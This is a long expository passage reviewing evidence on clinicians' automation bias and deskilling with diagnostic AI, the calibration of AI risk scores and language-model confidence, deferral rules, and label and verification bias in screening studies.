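### Wrong advice that doctors followed

Experiments on automation bias usually give doctors advice that the researchers know to be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several of them, including an early one by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. They believed a new AI system was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

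Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists did better, but they still rated less than half (45.5%) correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a smaller experiment in which the same nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% without AI to 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and did not change for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so it is uncertain whether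 very experienced readers are really unaffected, especially given the mammography result.

In screening, a cancer that the AI leaves unmarked is a more dangerous mistake than a false mark, which at least gives the doctor something to inspect. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the fall would matter even if the true effect were half as large. It also supports one explanation for the poor results of CAD in American practice, that radiologists came to trust unmarked images too much.

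In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. A human second reader who can see the first reader's opinion may be swayed in the same way.

Language models make review harder because they can justify a wrong answer in fluent prose. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult the model if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the model's advice on three cases. Sánchez reports that these physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received the model's unaltered advice. The trial can't show whether the course helped,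 because everyone had taken it, but the course did not remove the problem.

One trial in real clinics gives a more reassuring result. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), some doctors saw patients who had first used a chatbot, and the researchers checked whether those doctors copied its assessments. A program trained to sort the notes into groups could not reliably distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot's help, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But it is only weak evidence of whether doctors would have caught an error, because the test compared notes in general, not responses to advice known to be wrong.

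### Why checking weakens

Disease is rare in screening, which encourages both kinds of error. In the invented population of 10,000 people described earlier, the AI clears 9,455, of whom 12 have cancer, and flags 545, of whom 48 have cancer. A doctor who agreed with every negative result would be right 99.9% of the time, and one who dismissed every flag would be right 91% of the time. Doctors therefore learn from everyday experience to trust the AI's negative results and doubt its positive ones, although the cancers they most need to catch are the exceptions in each group.

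The exceptions are also infrequent. Readers in the AIMS study examined an average of 6,000 mammograms a year. At the rates in the example, such a reader would see about seven cancers a year that the AI had missed, or one every seven weeks. Even then, the reader might not learn of the mistake until the woman developed symptoms, perhaps years later. Meanwhile, the reader has another reason to stop looking closely after every cleared scan that seems to confirm the AI's answer.

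Time pressure makes this worse. If a careful check of a cleared scan took 30 seconds (an invented figure), a doctor would spend about six and a half hours checking scans for each AI miss, and might still overlook it. The AI's negative results save doctors time only if they examine those scans less closely than they would without the AI, which weakens the review.

These points come from arithmetic and reasoning, and the experiments did not test them directly. Laboratory studies have few readers, so they need many cancers and many errors to measure anything. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the mammograms came from women with cancer, and nearly a third of Dratsch's test cases had wrong advice. Such studies exaggerate how often doctors face an AI error, but not necessarily the share of those errors that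 doctors miss. Readers who see the AI fail every few cases have good reason to stay alert, whereas readers in a clinic may go weeks without seeing it fail.

### When the AI is switched off

A doctor who relies on the AI might also become worse at working without it, and so less able to catch what it misses. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

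Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen during the examination. Because it was on only some days, the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

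Chance probably does not explain the whole fall, but other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know the reason for 37% of the examinations. They also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which would have helped to test whether they looked less carefully.

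The detection rate on days when the AI was on also gives some reason for doubt. It was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% that the same centres had achieved before they had any AI. The difference could be chance, but a randomised trial of the same product had found a relative increase in detection of about 20%. Heavy reliance on the AI may have cancelled its benefit within months, or there may have been fewer adenomas to find. The before-and-after design cannot show which explanation is correct.

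The fall also varied between doctors and centres. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's fall could easily be chance. Centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as would happen if some of them had started with an unusually good three months. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change.

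Even if AI did cause the fall, the paper's title may be wrong to call it "deskilling". Budzyń and colleagues argue that general changes over time are an unlikely explanation because such experienced doctors would not lose or gain much skill in a few months. The same argument applies equally to a loss of skill from using AI. A drop in attention on days without the AI is more plausible, and it might be easier to reverse.

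Other researchers disagree about the size of the risk. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who urges caution about attributing the fall to AI alone. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a later study by Okumura and colleagues, presents the study as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from using AI. The Polish result is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance regularly, but weak evidence that AI damages it.

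It also raises a problem for trials in which the same doctors alternate between working with and without AI. In the Polish data, the rate with AI (25.3%) was higher than the rate without it (22.4%), but lower than the rate before AI was introduced (28.4%). If doctors do become less attentive when they work without the AI, some published gains are too large.

### Should a doctor check every result?

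In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), five radiology societies warn that recent studies cast doubt on whether doctors and AI catch each other's mistakes, since doctors may over-rely on AI or reject its good advice. People usually expect the doctor's review to work because somebody must be responsible for the diagnosis and because doctors and AI make partly different mistakes. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes human errors as often coming from fatigue or distraction, and AI errors as often coming from unfamiliar kinds of data or missing context. In principle, each can therefore catch the other's errors.

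The AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol want to divide the work between AI and radiologists instead. In an editorial in *Radiology*, they argue that merging the AI's work with the radiologist's produces both automation bias and its opposite, which they call automation neglect. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one of their models, in which the AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. In the other models, the AI and the radiologist do different steps for the same scan. AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* explains that the AI could gather background from the patient's records before the radiologist reads the scan, or summarize the radiologist's findings afterwards.

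Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company in 2024, according to Radiology Today, so he has a commercial interest here. But he doesn't claim that the technology is ready for everything he proposes. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, he says "We're not there yet" about general systems that could do the routine work of a senior trainee.

The result that most favours separation comes from a trial with a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through up to six difficult written cases. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. Most of the model's advantage was lost when physicians used it. But the written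 cases already contained the relevant facts, which a doctor in a clinic has to find first. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) also cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance.

In visual tasks, doctors and AI have often worked well together. MASAI's radiologists saw the AI's marks while reading and found more cancers without more false alarms. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, the adenoma detection rate was 54.8% with live AI marks and 40.4% without. Sánchez proposes that the result depends on how easily the doctor can check the advice. A doctor can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, but checking a language model's diagnosis may take as much thought as working it out afresh. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results better than a general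 claim that doctors and AI work badly together.

The AIMS study partly supports both sides. Arbitrators dismissed many of the AI's early warnings of cancer, as Rajpurkar and Topol would predict. But without arbitration, the first reader and the AI would together have recalled 11.8% of women without cancer instead of 3.2%, so screening programmes could not easily give it up.

The demand that doctors check "every output" covers flags and negative results alike, but the evidence for checking them is very different. Checking flags is manageable because they are few, and it removes most false alarms. Having a doctor check a scan after seeing the AI's negative result is a much weaker safeguard, if Taib's result holds in practice. It might even give false reassurance, because the records show that a doctor reviewed the scan. For negative results, it is better either to have a doctor read the scan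 without knowing the AI's answer or to let the AI clear it openly on its own and count its misses.

Dividing up the cases does not prevent those misses, but only makes clear who was responsible for catching them. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* simulated using the AI to filter the cases on which it had high confidence. Using the AI this way or as a second reader improved sensitivity by 1.9% to 2.5% and specificity by up to 0.6%. The simulation makes removing the doctor worth testing, but is not enough to justify it. A trial could randomly assign low-score scans to a doctor who sees the AI's result, a doctor who doesn't, or no doctor at all.

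### Designs that could improve review

Doctors can record their own opinion before they see the AI's, which preserves an independent reading and shows who later changed their mind. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), ten trainee radiologists read 112 examinations without AI and then again with its output. They changed 9.7% of their ratings, and their sensitivity, measured against expert opinion rather than confirmed cancer, rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. The trainees did not adopt every suggestion. However, no group saw the AI's answer from the start, so the study cannot show that recording an opinion first reduced automation bias.

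Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's result could also make doctors more likely to dismiss correct AI suggestions, because people tend to defend an opinion they have already given. One untested explanation for Goh's result is that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The AIMS arbitrators looked at the current and earlier mammograms before seeing the AI's marks and still dismissed many correct flags, though they did not record an opinion first. Recording an opinion first makes most sense where the main danger is that doctors accept a negative result too easily.

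For flags, the obvious remedy is to show doctors better evidence. The AIMS system drew boxes around suspicious areas but gave no score and did not identify the type of abnormality. Warren and colleagues suggest adding both, reducing the number of false marks and using earlier mammograms. The last two seem most promising because they address problems the study found. Fewer false marks would also give doctors more reason to take the remaining ones seriously.

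Written explanations are a riskier form of evidence. Sánchez points out that many methods produce the explanation after the AI has reached its answer and only approximate how it got there. Different methods can give contradictory reasons for the same result. A persuasive explanation may therefore increase the doctor's trust in an answer whether or not it is right. The explanation helps only if the doctor can check it against the scan or the record.

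The instructions given to reviewers also matter. In the Aberdeen safety net, de Vries and colleagues told the senior readers to recall women with subtle changes that might indicate cancer, not just those with plainly suspicious findings. The readers still dismissed nearly all of the AI's extra flags. It would take long follow-up to know how many of those dismissals were wrong.

Sánchez warns that it is hard for a clinic to judge doctors' review by counting how often they overrule the AI. A rate near zero could mean that doctors have stopped checking or that the AI is very accurate, and a high rate could come from careful review or from impatience with false alarms.

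Planted test cases would avoid that ambiguity. A clinic could add old mammograms with known cancers to a doctor's normal workload, some of them with a false negative result from the AI, and count how many the doctor catches. The case for this rests on arithmetic, not trials. Fifty planted cases would make up less than 1% of the 6,000 examinations a doctor reads each year, but provide as many AI misses as about seven years of ordinary work in the earlier example. If the doctor caught 30 of the 50, the true rate could still be anywhere between about 46% and 74%. That is precise enough to distinguish a doctor who catches most AI misses from one who catches few, but not to rank colleagues with similar results.

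The tests would have to look like ordinary cases, and the clinic would have to remove them before they triggered a letter to a patient. Readers who know about the tests might become more suspicious of every scan, and could then catch more cancers but raise more false alarms, so the clinic would need to track its recall rate alongside the test results.

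## When can the AI's risk scores be read as probabilities?

Many diagnostic systems produce a score between 0 and 1, which can be read as a probability only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated risks match observed frequencies. For example, about 10% of patients given a score of 0.10 should have the disease. A system can rank patients correctly by risk without being calibrated. The area under the curve measures this ranking ability, called discrimination. In London, Google's AI continued to rank women very well, but its threshold flagged far more of them than planned.

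*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing every estimate by 100 would not change the patients' ranking, so the area under the curve would stay the same. But a woman with a 90% risk would get an estimate of 0.9%, and her surgeon would see no reason for a major cancer operation.

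Real models can also rank patients well but predict their risks inaccurately. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on 2 million UK patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2 (area under the curve 0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated their risk. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, they would treat 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using QRISK2, and 206 using NICE Framingham.

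A well-calibrated model can still be useless. English screening finds cancer in 9 of every 1,000 women, so a model that gave every woman a 0.9% risk would be well calibrated for those cancers but would not show which women were more likely to have one. Studies therefore need to report both calibration and ranking, but many report only ranking. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models for heart surgery, studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

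### Measuring calibration

The simplest check compares the number of people who have the disease with the number the model predicted:

observed-to-expected ratio = number of people with the disease ÷ sum of their and everyone else's stated risks

If a model gives each of 1,000 people a 10% risk of a disease, about 100 of them should have it. If only 60 do, the ratio of observed to expected cases is 0.6, so the model overstated the risk. A ratio above 1 means it understated the risk. In a test on 894 women, the ADNEX model had a ratio of 1.23, because 434 women had malignant tumours but its estimates added up to only about 353. Its area under the curve was still 0.91, which means it usually gave women with malignant tumours a higher risk than women without them.

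A ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out, such as risks that are too high for the sickest patients and too low for the healthiest. The calibration slope detects this pattern. It uses odds, which are the risk divided by one minus the risk, so a 10% risk is odds of 1 to 9. Statisticians fit this equation to the patients' outcomes:

log odds of disease = a + b × log odds of the stated risk

The slope, b, is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the stated risks are too extreme. The usual cause is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. For example, a model of coronary artery disease had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. If that had been its only error, a stated risk of 90% would have meant an actual risk of about 80%, and a stated risk of 10% would have meant about 20%.

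The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means the stated risks are too high on average. In the example with 1,000 people it is −0.55, so the true odds are about 57% of the stated odds. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes a positive intercept as overestimation, the reverse of the usual reading, so it is worth checking which sign convention a paper uses.

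A calibration curve gives more detail by plotting the observed share of patients with the disease against the predicted risk. With perfect calibration, the curve is a diagonal line. ADNEX's curve was almost entirely above the diagonal, so the model underestimated the risk for nearly everyone. Another model might underestimate it only for patients at high risk.

Two other common measures each reduce performance to one number. The first is the Brier score:

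Brier score = average of (stated risk − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease

A lower Brier score is better, but the score combines calibration with ranking and also depends on how common the disease is. In the example with 1,000 people, the model overstated the risk by two thirds and scored 0.0580. Giving everyone the correct risk of 6% would have scored 0.0564, which is only slightly better. A low Brier score for a rare disease is therefore weak evidence that the model is well calibrated.

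The second, expected calibration error, puts patients with similar stated risks into groups, known as bins:

expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of patients in the bin × gap between the average stated risk and the observed share with the disease)

The measured calibration error depends on how patients are grouped into bins. Suppose half of the patients have a stated risk of 20% and the other half 40%, but the true shares with the disease are 10% and 50%. With everyone in one bin, the average stated risk and the observed share are both 30%, so the error is zero. With a separate bin for each half, the error is 10 percentage points.

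Using many small bins creates the opposite problem. In a bin of ten patients who all have a true risk of 10%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 7 percentage points between the predicted risk and the observed rate, even if the model is perfect. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with the number of patients. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that changing from 10 bins to 20 altered GPT-5.2's calibration error on a general knowledge test by up to about 13% in relative terms, because most of its stated confidences were 90, 95 or 100. Two published errors are therefore comparable only if the researchers chose the bins in the same way.

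### When the disease is rarer

A model can lose its calibration when it moves to a new clinic, even if it works exactly as well as before. Suppose a model is calibrated where 10% of patients are ill, and a hospital starts using it where only 1% are. If only the prevalence differs, a given score is still as many times more common among ill patients than among healthy ones. What has changed is the odds of disease before anyone looks at the score:

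corrected odds = stated odds × (new odds of disease ÷ old odds of disease)

The old odds are 1 to 9 and the new odds are 1 to 99, so every patient's odds should be divided by 11. A stated risk of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. This becomes 1 to 11, which is a risk of 1 in 12, or about 8%. A stated 90% becomes 45%, and a stated 10% becomes 1%.

The correction is especially large for screening AI, because developers often train on collections with a much higher share of cancers than a screening clinic sees. If half of the training cases had cancer and the clinic finds cancer in 9 of every 1,000 people screened, a risk score of 90% should be corrected to about 8%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) tested how such differences affect calibration on 30 medical image tasks, using models developed on balanced data. Calibration error generally increased as the mix of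 cases moved further from balance.

In practice, prevalence is rarely the only difference. Of the patients used to develop the coronary model, 31% had the disease, compared with 44% in Innsbruck. The formula would have multiplied every patient's odds by about 1.7. But the model overstated the risk in Innsbruck, so the correction would have increased the error. The patients must have differed in other ways, or the two groups of hospitals may have measured something differently.

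### Recalibrating on local data

It is safer to compare the stated risks with outcomes in the clinic's own patients. If they differ, the smallest correction changes only the intercept, which shifts everyone's log odds by the same amount. A clinic with more data can also correct the slope. Neither correction changes the order of the patients, so poor ranking remains. Refitting the whole model can change the order, but it needs more data. In Innsbruck, refitting brought the predicted risks closer to the observed rates.

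A clinic that judges recalibration by accuracy alone can reject a better model. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its calibration improved, but its accuracy at the usual 10% threshold got worse. The original model had understated the risks, so the correction moved more women above 10%, which caught more cancers but also produced more false alarms. The recalibrated model was still better, because using a 10% threshold means treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary major operation, whereas accuracy gives both errors equal weight.

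Recalibration also has to be repeated as patients and equipment change, and retraining a model can undo it.

### Patients with the same score

A model's risk scores can be right on average but wrong for each group of patients. Suppose it gives 1,000 people a 10% risk and 100 have the disease, so the ratio of observed to predicted cases is exactly 1. If 75 of the 100 come from one half of the group and 25 from the other, the true risks are 15% and 5%. Correcting the overall average can't fix this, because it is already right. The two halves might be different hospitals, age groups or X-ray machines, so the clinic has to check each separately. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* reports these checks for a hospital system by race, gender, hospital and type of insurance.

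Even when every subgroup passes this check, patients with the same score can have different risks. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* distinguishes the risk among people with the same characteristics from the risk among people with the same prediction. Many combinations of characteristics can produce a score of 10%, and calibration only requires that the people who receive that score have an average risk of 10%. Van Calster and colleagues use the term "strong calibration" for predictions that are correct for every combination, which they consider practically unachievable.

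The model may also lack information that a doctor has, such as the earlier mammograms that the AIs in Aberdeen and London did not use. A doctor who lowers the stated risk because a suspicious area has not changed for years is using the score properly, unless the AI already used the earlier images.

### Letting the AI decide only the confident cases

If the score is more reliable at its extremes, the AI could decide those cases and leave the rest to a doctor. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of this approach. The AI classed scans that scored below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and a radiologist decided the rest. The results below come from past scans at two German screening sites that had not supplied any training data.

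| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI for confident cases, radiologist for the rest | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was less accurate than the radiologist overall but more accurate on cases where its score was very high or very low, so the two together did better than either alone. The AI cleared 63% of scans as normal. When it was set to clear scans more readily and flag them less readily, it cleared 73.8%, but the gain in sensitivity disappeared.

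These figures probably overstate the AI's accuracy, because the data included only cancers that screening had found. If both original readers missed a cancer and the AI also cleared the scan, the AI's error was not counted. The simulation also assumed that nobody would overrule the AI's confident answers. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study and employed several of the researchers. Eisemann and colleagues later studied Vara's software in live screening and found good results, but radiologists still made the decisions, so the results do not show that the AI could safely decide cases alone.

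Two fixed thresholds don't account for how good the doctors are. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that does. CoDoC learns from past cases that include the AI's score, the doctor's opinion and the true diagnosis. For each score, it estimates whether the AI or the doctor is more likely to be right, given how much the clinic values sensitivity relative to specificity. It sends cases to the doctor at scores where the doctor does better. CoDoC doesn't change the AI itself, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product.

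On past UK mammograms, CoDoC raised specificity from 96.1% with ordinary double reading to 96.9%, without losing sensitivity, and cut human reads from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The researchers also tested it with five commercial tuberculosis products on chest X-rays from Dhaka. It improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of them but gave no benefit for the two most accurate. Those two hardly improved even when the researchers fitted a more flexible rule to the test cases themselves, which should exaggerate any gain. A clinic should therefore check whether its doctors are better than the AI in any range of scores before it adopts such a rule.

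A Dutch team has since tested a version in which the AI estimates its uncertainty separately from the cancer risk. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* reports that this version cut radiologists' work by 38% on more than 40,000 past examinations, with no change in recall or cancer detection. The AI's area under the curve was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was not, according to Healthcare in Europe. Even when it was certain, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists. The AI would have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist. Sarah Verboom, who led the study, suggested that women might find the approach more acceptable if radiologists reviewed those recalls.

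*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that a related rule for grading liver scarring on CT scans reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. The method may therefore be useful beyond screening.

### How overconfidence breaks these rules

All of these rules rely on most of the AI's mistakes being in the uncertain cases, which a doctor will see. An overconfident AI also makes some of its mistakes in cases that nobody checks. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and lets the AI clear 6,000 women with a stated risk of 0.1% each. The programme should expect to miss 6 cancers in that group. If the true risk is 0.3%, it misses 18 of the 60 cancers and may not find out for years.

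If the AI's scores are miscalibrated but still rank patients in the right order, the programme can recalibrate them or move the threshold. If the AI gives its wrong answers the same confidence as its correct ones, neither will help, because any threshold that keeps the correct answers also keeps the wrong ones. Language models often have this second problem when they report their own confidence.

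### Confidence stated by language models

A user can ask a language model for a diagnosis and a confidence from 0 to 100. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested whether that number could be used to decide which cases go to a doctor. They gave 3,888 slices from brain scans to eight models that accept images and asked whether each slice showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. Some slices came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the rest from healthy volunteers.

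For the patients' slices, the researchers looked for a confidence threshold above which at most 5% of answers were wrong. None of the eight models had one, even though the researchers could choose the threshold after seeing the results. When they allowed 10% of answers to be wrong, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could answer more than 2.5%.

Gemma-4-12B's confidence mostly reflected which answer it gave. Across both groups, its average confidence was 97% when it reported an abnormality and about 90% when it answered "no", whether the answer was right or wrong. Recalibration could lower these numbers but could not separate correct answers from wrong ones.

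Testing only on healthy volunteers would have hidden how often InternVL2.5-8B missed abnormalities. It was right on 95.7% of the volunteers' slices, so it met the 5% error limit without referring any to a doctor, but it missed 58% of the slices with abnormalities. A model that always answered "no" would have scored even higher on the volunteers' slices.

This test was hard and probably understates what AI can do with a full scan. The models saw only single slices, all eight were open-weight models that the researchers could run themselves, and the reference labels included changes caused by treatment. The results are still strong evidence against trusting these models' stated confidence without checking it on the patients who will be affected.

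Other recent tests had similar results. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that every open model it tested on questions about medical images was overconfident, and larger models were no better. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) added uncertain wording to 500 medical questions. The models' accuracy fell, but their confidence did not adjust to match. Some also gave confident answers when the correct option was missing.

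The results are better for finding facts in patients' records. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B answered 95.0% of multiple-choice questions correctly, with an expected calibration error of 3.9 percentage points. Llama-3.1-70B was slightly more accurate, at 95.7%, but its calibration error was 12.3 points. Because it was wrong 4.3% of the time, overconfidence can explain at most 4.3 of those points, and the rest must come from confidence that was too low. Underconfidence is the safer mistake for a rule that sends uncertain cases to a doctor, because it takes up the doctor's time but does not hide errors.

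## Which outcomes can the AI learn from, and which are never seen?

To check an AI's risk scores, a clinic has to know which patients turned out to have the disease. The recorded answer for each case is called its label. Developers use labels to train a model and to evaluate it, so a wrong label can distort both steps. In screening, many labels are wrong or missing because most people don't get a test that could settle the diagnosis.

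### Five kinds of label

These are the main labels for a screened person, from the quickest to the slowest:

| Label | Usual delay | Main errors | What a model trained on it learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One doctor's opinion | Minutes to days | Misses and false alarms | To read like that doctor |
| Agreement among several doctors | Days to weeks | Cancers they all miss | To read like a careful panel |
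| Biopsy | Weeks | Exists only for people someone suspected | To find cancers like those already found |
| Later diagnosis in a cancer registry | Months to years | Includes cancers that began after the scan | To find some cancers that doctors missed |
| Death from the disease | Years to decades | Rare, and depends on treatment | Little about any single scan |

A model trained on doctors' opinions learns to imitate doctors, including their mistakes. Suppose a developer labels a scan "suspicious" whenever the programme recalled the woman, and "healthy" otherwise. In England, about three in four women whose scans were labelled "suspicious" would not have cancer, and every woman with an interval cancer would have her earlier scan labelled "healthy". Most interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier scan, so mislabelling those scans probably does little harm. Mislabelling scans with visible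 signs is worse, because it teaches the model to ignore real signs of cancer.

A model trained to imitate doctors can still read scans better than the average doctor. If half of all doctors would notice a certain faint sign, a model trained on many doctors' readings will give scans with that sign a middling score, and with a low enough threshold it will flag all of them. But if doctors always dismiss a sign, the model learns to dismiss it too.

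*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using experts' consistent judgements in place of outcomes that nobody observed. Agreement among doctors removes one reader's mistakes but not the mistakes they share, so this seems reasonable for plainly healthy scans but risky for faint cancers. In the AIMS arbitration study, pairs of readers dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged, and a model trained on their decisions would learn that all 93 scans were healthy.

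Later diagnoses can teach a model to do better than doctors, because the label does not depend on anyone having noticed the cancer on the scan. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* examined 120 interval cancers to which an AI had given its highest score. The AI had marked the right place on the earlier scan in 93 of them. Four radiologists reviewed the scans knowing where each cancer was, and judged only 25 of the 93 possibly visible. A developer who relied on doctors' opinions would have labelled the other 68 scans healthy in the training data, and a test against those opinions would have counted the AI's marks on them as false alarms. The sample contained only women with cancer, though, so it can't show how many healthy women had similar marks.

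A biopsy is usually much more reliable than an opinion about a scan, but it can miss disease. *Does It Make Sense to Perform Prostate Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Men* reports that a biopsy may miss up to 30% to 40% of prostate cancers, and treats two uneventful years of follow-up as better evidence than a biopsy that a man has no significant cancer.

Cancer screening is meant to prevent deaths, but death is a poor label for a single scan. If treatment cures a woman, her record shows no death from cancer, and a model trained on deaths would learn that her tumour was harmless. Deaths are more useful for comparing groups in a trial.

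### When only some people get the deciding test

Suppose 100 people have a disease. The AI flags 70 of them, doctors find 20 of the others, and both miss the last 10. The programme knows of 90 cases, so it calculates the AI's sensitivity as 70/90, or 78%, although the true figure is 70%. If the doctors had found only 5 of the others, the calculation would give 70/75, or 93%. If they had investigated only the people the AI flagged, it would give 70/70, or 100%. The calculated sensitivity rises as doctors find fewer of the cases the AI missed, even though the AI's performance hasn't changed.

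This is partial verification, in which only some of the people tested, usually those flagged, get the test that settles the diagnosis. Machine-learning researchers call it the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples outside medicine, including lending, where a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented group of 500 people who have a scan:

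| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Disease found | Estimated disease in the whole row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Using only the people who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35/60, or 58%. The correction assumes that disease is as common in the rest of each row as among those who had a biopsy:

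estimated disease in a row = people in the row × (disease found ÷ number who had a biopsy)

corrected sensitivity = estimated disease with an abnormal scan ÷ estimated disease in both rows

This gives a corrected sensitivity of 67/117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%. Without the correction, the scan appears to find nearly all disease but raise many false alarms. The correction reverses both conclusions.

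Another way to do the calculation is to weight each person who had a biopsy by the inverse of their chance of having one. One in ten people with a normal scan had a biopsy, so each of those who did counts as ten people, and the 5 missed cases become 50. The answer is the same here, but weighting is easier to extend when the chance of a biopsy also depends on factors such as age or symptoms.

Both calculations assume that the decision to do a biopsy depended only on recorded facts. Suppose the 40 people with normal scans who had biopsies were chosen because a doctor felt a lump and didn't write it down. They would then be more likely to have the disease than the other 360, who had no biopsy. If none of the 360 had it, the scan's true sensitivity would be about 93%, not 57%. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that nobody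 can test this assumption with the data at hand, because the facts needed are the missing ones. They recommend multiple imputation, which fills in each missing diagnosis several times with plausible values based on everything known about the patient. This uses more of the record but still relies on the assumption, as do the newer methods that Arifin and Yusof (2025) propose in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*.

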